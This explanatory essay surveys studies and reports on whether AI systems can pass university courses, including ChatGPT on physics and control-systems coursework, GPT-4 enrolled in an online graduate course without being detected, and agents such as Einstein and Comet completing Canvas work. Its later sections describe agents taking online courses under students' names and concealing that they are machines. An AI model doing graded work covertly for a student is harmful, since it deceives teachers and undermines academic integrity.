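Gerd Kortemeyer of ETH Zurich had previously taught introductory physics at Michigan State University. For *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, he gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT homework from that course, a programming exercise, a final examination and the "clicker" questions that students answer during a lecture. He then combined the marks using typical weights for the course:

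0.20 × 55% + 0.05 × 93% + 0.05 × 120% + 0.70 × 47% = 54.55%

The terms are, in order, for homework, clicker questions, programming and examinations. The programming mark is above 100% because ChatGPT earned a bonus for adding a graph to its program. The total corresponds to a grade of 1.5, enough for credit. The coursework raised the grade from the 1.0 that the examination alone would have earned.

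ChatGPT had help with that coursework. It got up to five attempts at most homework problems, and between attempts Kortemeyer gave it hints, as a classmate or teaching assistant might. He also pointed out the mistakes in its program. Real students could get this kind of help too, though presumably it was sometimes wrong, unlike Kortemeyer's. ChatGPT could not process images at the time, so he described the graphs in words and left out one problem whose diagram was too hard to describe.

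The grade of 1.5 is an estimate because ChatGPT never took the course as it ran. The materials came from different years, and one first-semester examination stood in for all the examinations in a two-semester sequence. ChatGPT also made calculation errors on 25 of the 51 numerical homework problems. Newer models have largely overcome this weakness, so the grade is now mainly of historical interest.

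### A control systems course with 115 deliverables

In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik tested ChatGPT on about 115 pieces of work from one course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The course, required for third-year aerospace engineering students, covers control systems such as those that keep an aircraft steady. The work came from autumn 2024 and included 92 homework questions, two midterms, a final examination and three programming projects with written reports.

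The researchers followed a "minimal effort" protocol, which imitates a student who pastes each question into the free version of ChatGPT and hands in the reply. They tried uploading screenshots of the questions, retyping the mathematics in simple notation, and supplying the relevant lecture notes before each question. ChatGPT did best with the lecture notes:

| Part of the course | Weight (inferred) | ChatGPT | Class average |
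|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Examinations | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.24% | 84.99% |

The weights of 20, 50 and 30 are inferred from the averages, because these round numbers reproduce both totals. ChatGPT and the average student would each have received a B.

ChatGPT did better than the class on the examinations but almost 17 points worse on the projects, so its grade depended heavily on how much the projects counted. If the projects had counted for 60% of the grade, with the other parts reduced in proportion, ChatGPT would have scored about 75% and the class about 83%.

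In the projects, ChatGPT's code usually did the basic job, but it often failed when it had to work with other parts of a system or handle errors. Its reports described methods fairly well but justified design decisions poorly, which limits the credit a marker can give for those decisions. The reports also contained needlessly precise numbers and advanced concepts that the course did not cover.

The final examination was easier to prepare for than most. Its automatically graded half repeated homework problems with different numbers, and ChatGPT scored 97.4% on it. The written half mostly reused midterm problems with small changes, and ChatGPT scored 86.5%. The students had received the midterm solutions, so the researchers gave them to ChatGPT too, but this hardly improved its score. Puthumanaillam and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was poor at applying a solution to a similar problem. It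 may instead have been able to use the methods without the solutions, and lost marks for other reasons.

People did more for ChatGPT than the protocol's name implies. For each piece of work, they chose the lecture notes on the concepts it tested, which takes some knowledge of the course. They pasted in the questions, converted the answers into the required format and asked for project reports one section at a time. When the homework site marked an answer wrong, they told ChatGPT and let it try again, as students were also allowed to do. They did not correct or improve its answers, but they kept track of what was due and handed it in. The study therefore measured the quality of ChatGPT's work, not its ability to get through a semester by itself.

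### GPT-4 in an online master's course

Newton reports in *An AI Chatbot Took A Graduate Course And Got An A* that researchers secretly enrolled GPT-4 in an online master's-level course in health administration at a university in South Carolina. It took part in discussion boards and live online seminars for nearly a whole semester without anyone noticing it was a chatbot, and it got very high marks on written work and quizzes.

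This study has an advantage over the Illinois study because the teaching staff treated GPT-4 as an ordinary student. GPT-4 also had to respond to what classmates wrote, which past exam papers don't require. However, the chatbot of that period mainly produced text and could not manage a semester's work on a course site by itself. The researchers presumably gave it the course material and posted its replies, and someone or something had to speak or type for it in the seminars. GPT-4 therefore earned the A with help from the people who operated it.

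Health administration also suits a language model well, since much of the work is reading and writing. One course in the subject provides little evidence about whether a model could complete a degree with requirements such as a chemistry laboratory or a year of design projects.

Researchers have tested models across more of a degree by using only written assessments. *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program* (2023) covers a series of modules in one bachelor's programme. GPT models scored above 95% on many examinations but were seriously weak at mathematical computation. According to the paper, some of these examinations allowed aids, and the pattern of questions often stayed the same from year to year. A student could therefore have used a model to prepare a nearly perfect set of notes without breaking the rules.

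*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* also leaves out project work. These studies cover much of a degree's breadth, but they treat each course separately, so no system had to manage four courses in the same week.

### The MIT committee's judgement

The MIT committee that reported on AI in teaching in August 2026 made a broader claim than any of these studies. It said that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment, including essays, proofs, coding assignments and problems in mathematics and science. The Next Web reported this claim in the committee's own words.

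This is a judgement by people who know the assignments well. They met weekly in the spring of 2026, ran surveys, held listening sessions and studied other universities' policies. They do not report any trial in which staff marked assignments completed by a model.

The surveys measured use and attitudes, so they can't fill this gap. In a separate survey by MIT's student newspaper in autumn 2025, more than half of the undergraduates who responded said they used language models to complete coursework. Students would probably not do this so often if the answers were useless, but the survey does not show what grades the models would have earned unaided.

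A "credible" solution may also fall short of a good one. ChatGPT's project reports at Illinois were credible enough to earn 65.8% when it was given the lecture notes, but the average student did much better on projects. The committee thought the best paid tools of 2026 could complete substantial course projects overnight, so the gap at Illinois may have narrowed since 2024, though a new test with marked projects would be needed to measure by how much.

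The claim covers only the written work in an MIT degree. The committee thought that learning goals for laboratories, projects and performance might need little adjustment. It recommended assessments less vulnerable to AI, such as oral examinations, portfolios built over a semester, and take-home assignments followed by a conversation in class. It also wanted every subject to include regular in-person work with other people, such as graded discussions or group projects with weekly staff meetings. If universities adopt these proposals, a degree will be harder for a machine to earn in 2030 than it would have been in 2023, even if the syllabus stays the same.

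The committee also heard that some instructors were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduates as research assistants. Undergraduate research is a large part of an MIT education, and 93% of undergraduates take part in the university's research programme. The instructors' interest suggests that agents can do some of the work, but the programme exists to train students, with useful output as a by-product.

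### Learning between terms and choosing courses

Students have to remember what they learn from one course to the next, since econometrics in the spring relies on statistics from the autumn. Doing the coursework would not change ChatGPT, so Kortemeyer gave it the course's standard multiple-choice test of basic mechanics only once. Students normally took the test at the beginning and end of the course to measure what they had learned. ChatGPT scored 18 out of 30, roughly the level of someone who has just grasped the basic concepts.

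In the Illinois study, adding lecture notes to the typed questions raised ChatGPT's scores by only 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points in each category of work, with several attempts allowed both with and without the notes. This small gain suggests that ChatGPT had processed most of what it needed before the semester began, so the study can't show whether it could learn a subject by taking a course in it.

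The course studies did not test whether an agent can use saved notes to retain what it learned from one term to the next. A researcher could test this with two linked courses on material too new to be in the agent's training text, giving the agent only its first-term notes in the second term. If it did well in the first course and badly in the second, its notes had probably failed to preserve something a good student would have remembered.

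The existing evidence also doesn't cover choosing courses. In the physics and Illinois studies, the researchers chose the course, and they had reason to choose one that they taught or had taught. A language model can read a university's degree rules and propose a timetable that satisfies them, which is an ordinary text task. Revising the timetable when something goes wrong is harder. For example, a student who fails a compulsory course in the spring may have to retake it in the autumn and postpone another course that depends on it.

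### Bina48 and other enrolled machines

Bina48, the humanoid robot that took a philosophy course at Notre Dame de Namur University in 2017, did several things that the chatbot studies did not test. Inside Higher Ed reports that it gave a presentation with a student partner and debated students from the US Military Academy at West Point about lethal and nonlethal weapons. A former mayor of Belmont, the university's home town, judged Bina48 and its classmates the winners.

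These events show that a machine can be included in group work and oral presentations, but not how much it contributed. The debate was a team result, so a well-prepared classmate could have made up for a weak partner. William Barry, who taught the course, told Axios that Bina48 did not read from a script. He also said that it changed its store of knowledge during the semester, which would make it more like a student than the ChatGPT tested in the physics study. But Barry was hardly a neutral witness, since he had helped prepare Bina48 and it had been a guest speaker in his classes for several years.

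Barry had also picked the course. Bina48 reportedly expressed a wish to go to college, and he suggested his course on the philosophy of love because love was a concept the robot didn't understand. He and his students then set out to teach the robot about love. That may have been good for the class, but a teacher doesn't normally make one student's education a project for the others.

Accounts differ on what Bina48 earned. Axios reports a grade of "superior quality", while Inside Higher Ed describes a certificate of participation signed by the provost. Both could be true, because a teacher can grade someone who is not taking a course for credit. Bina48 probably earned no credit towards a degree, since a certificate of participation does not normally carry any and the robot was due to join Barry's next course as a "guest student".

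Other universities have since admitted machines. Ferris State University in Michigan enrolled two AI students, the University of Applied Arts Vienna enrolled an AI called Flynn in 2025, and the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a robot the same year. Admission shows that a university was willing to take part, perhaps for research, art or publicity. To count towards Goertzel's criterion, the admission would have to lead to a transcript of graded courses and a record of what people did on the machine's behalf. None of these machines is known to have earned a degree, and a student who started a bachelor's or doctorate in 2025 would not normally have finished by late 2026.

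### Laboratory work

The chatbot studies included no laboratory work. At Michigan State, the physics laboratories were separate courses, so ChatGPT's estimated grade leaves them out. The Illinois projects required programming, data analysis and reports, all of which a chatbot can produce as text. Bina48's philosophy course had no laboratory either.

Some research laboratories use robots for repetitive work, such as moving measured amounts of liquid between containers, usually with equipment arranged to suit the robot. Teaching laboratories are arranged for people, and the tasks vary. A student may have to align a laser one week and trace a missing signal to a loose wire in a circuit the next. The student also has to share a bench, follow safety instructions and clean up.

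Performing one of these experiments well would not show that a robot could complete a laboratory course, which has perhaps ten experiments, and the student usually sees each set of apparatus for the first time that day. No robot is known to have completed such a course as of 2026. A person could follow the model's instructions and read measurements aloud to it, but the person would then supply the skills that the course is supposed to teach.

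### Agents that log in to course sites

Online courses avoid this problem, and agents can now use the websites that deliver them. Canvas is one of the most widely used. Teachers post lectures and assignments there, and students hand in work, take quizzes and write in discussion forums.

The boldest claims that AI can complete courses come from companies that sell agents. In 2026 Companion.AI advertised Einstein, an agent that would do a student's courses. 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* reports that the company promised Einstein would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join discussions. According to Futurism's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas*, the company also said Einstein would check for new assignments daily and submit them before the deadline without further instructions.

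These claims are advertising, but if they were true, Einstein would do most of what people did for ChatGPT at Illinois. Futurism cautions that Einstein's work might be poor and that people might secretly do some of it. Neither article reports an independent test of Einstein on a course, so there is no grade to compare with a student's.

Anna Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin in California, tested a different product, Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Mills's *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* reports that Comet started completing quizzes straight away in a free Canvas account. This is good evidence that an agent can navigate the site and answer questions there, and Mills had no product to sell. However, the demonstration was short and did not cover a full graded semester.

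*Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) describes a more systematic way to test such skills. The researchers set up Canvas with invented students, teachers, courses and assignments. They had an OpenAI model write a task for each of the 165 pages in Canvas's student guide, then corrected the tasks by hand and removed any step-by-step instructions copied from the guide. Tasks like these can show whether an agent can use the site's features, such as submitting an assignment, but not whether the assignment would pass.

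California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) nevertheless treats the combination of these abilities as a present danger to fully online courses, warning that students may use agents to log in to Canvas, find required work and complete it autonomously. By August 2026, the concern had spread from single assignments to whole courses. Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students’ online courses* relays a New York Times report that students can hand an online course to an agent, which can watch recorded lectures, write papers, take tests and discuss the material with classmates.

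The New York Times also asked leading AI tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to write papers on a student's behalf, and none refused. That test does not show what grades the papers would earn. AI companies have not stopped their agents from logging in to course sites, and the sites have no foolproof way to block them. Some educators have asked the companies to make agents identify themselves, but the companies have resisted, citing privacy and security.

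Agents have therefore probably earned passing grades in some online courses already, under the names of the students who used them. Nobody knows how many, because the students have good reason to hide it. It is also unclear how much these students still do themselves, such as passing identity checks, sitting supervised examinations or rewriting a paper that sounds wrong. The less they do, the closer the agent comes to taking the course itself rather than serving as a tool.

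### Whether any system has passed

No AI system is known to have passed the robot college student test as Goertzel worded it. None has earned a degree, and the closest to doing so was Bina48, which took one course and probably received no credit. Language models can now do much of the written work for many degrees, but the people who tested them selected the courses, supplied the material and left out laboratory work.

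A current agent would be most likely to complete an online degree made up of written work. Such a degree would not require a body, and even a 2024 version of ChatGPT earned a B on the work of a difficult engineering course. The agent would still have to work for several years through courses that depend on one another, relying on whatever notes it had saved, and cope with any supervised examinations or interviews. It is debatable whether such a degree would satisfy wording that refers to a robot and to taking classes "in the same way as humans."

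The online version of the test requires only one course. The strongest case for a pass is GPT-4's semester in South Carolina, where it took part in the class, got an A and went unnoticed. That case is weak if the system has to handle the whole course by itself, from logging in to submitting the last assignment, because GPT-4 presumably relied on the researchers for much of that.

An agent from 2026 could very likely pass even on this stricter reading, at least in a course with no supervised examination. Each of the necessary abilities has been shown in some system. Comet could operate the site, and older models could already produce work that earned good grades. But no documented case combines these abilities. Such a case would require a university to agree to enrol an agent, the usual staff to grade its work without knowing which student it was, and researchers to record every time a person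 intervened.
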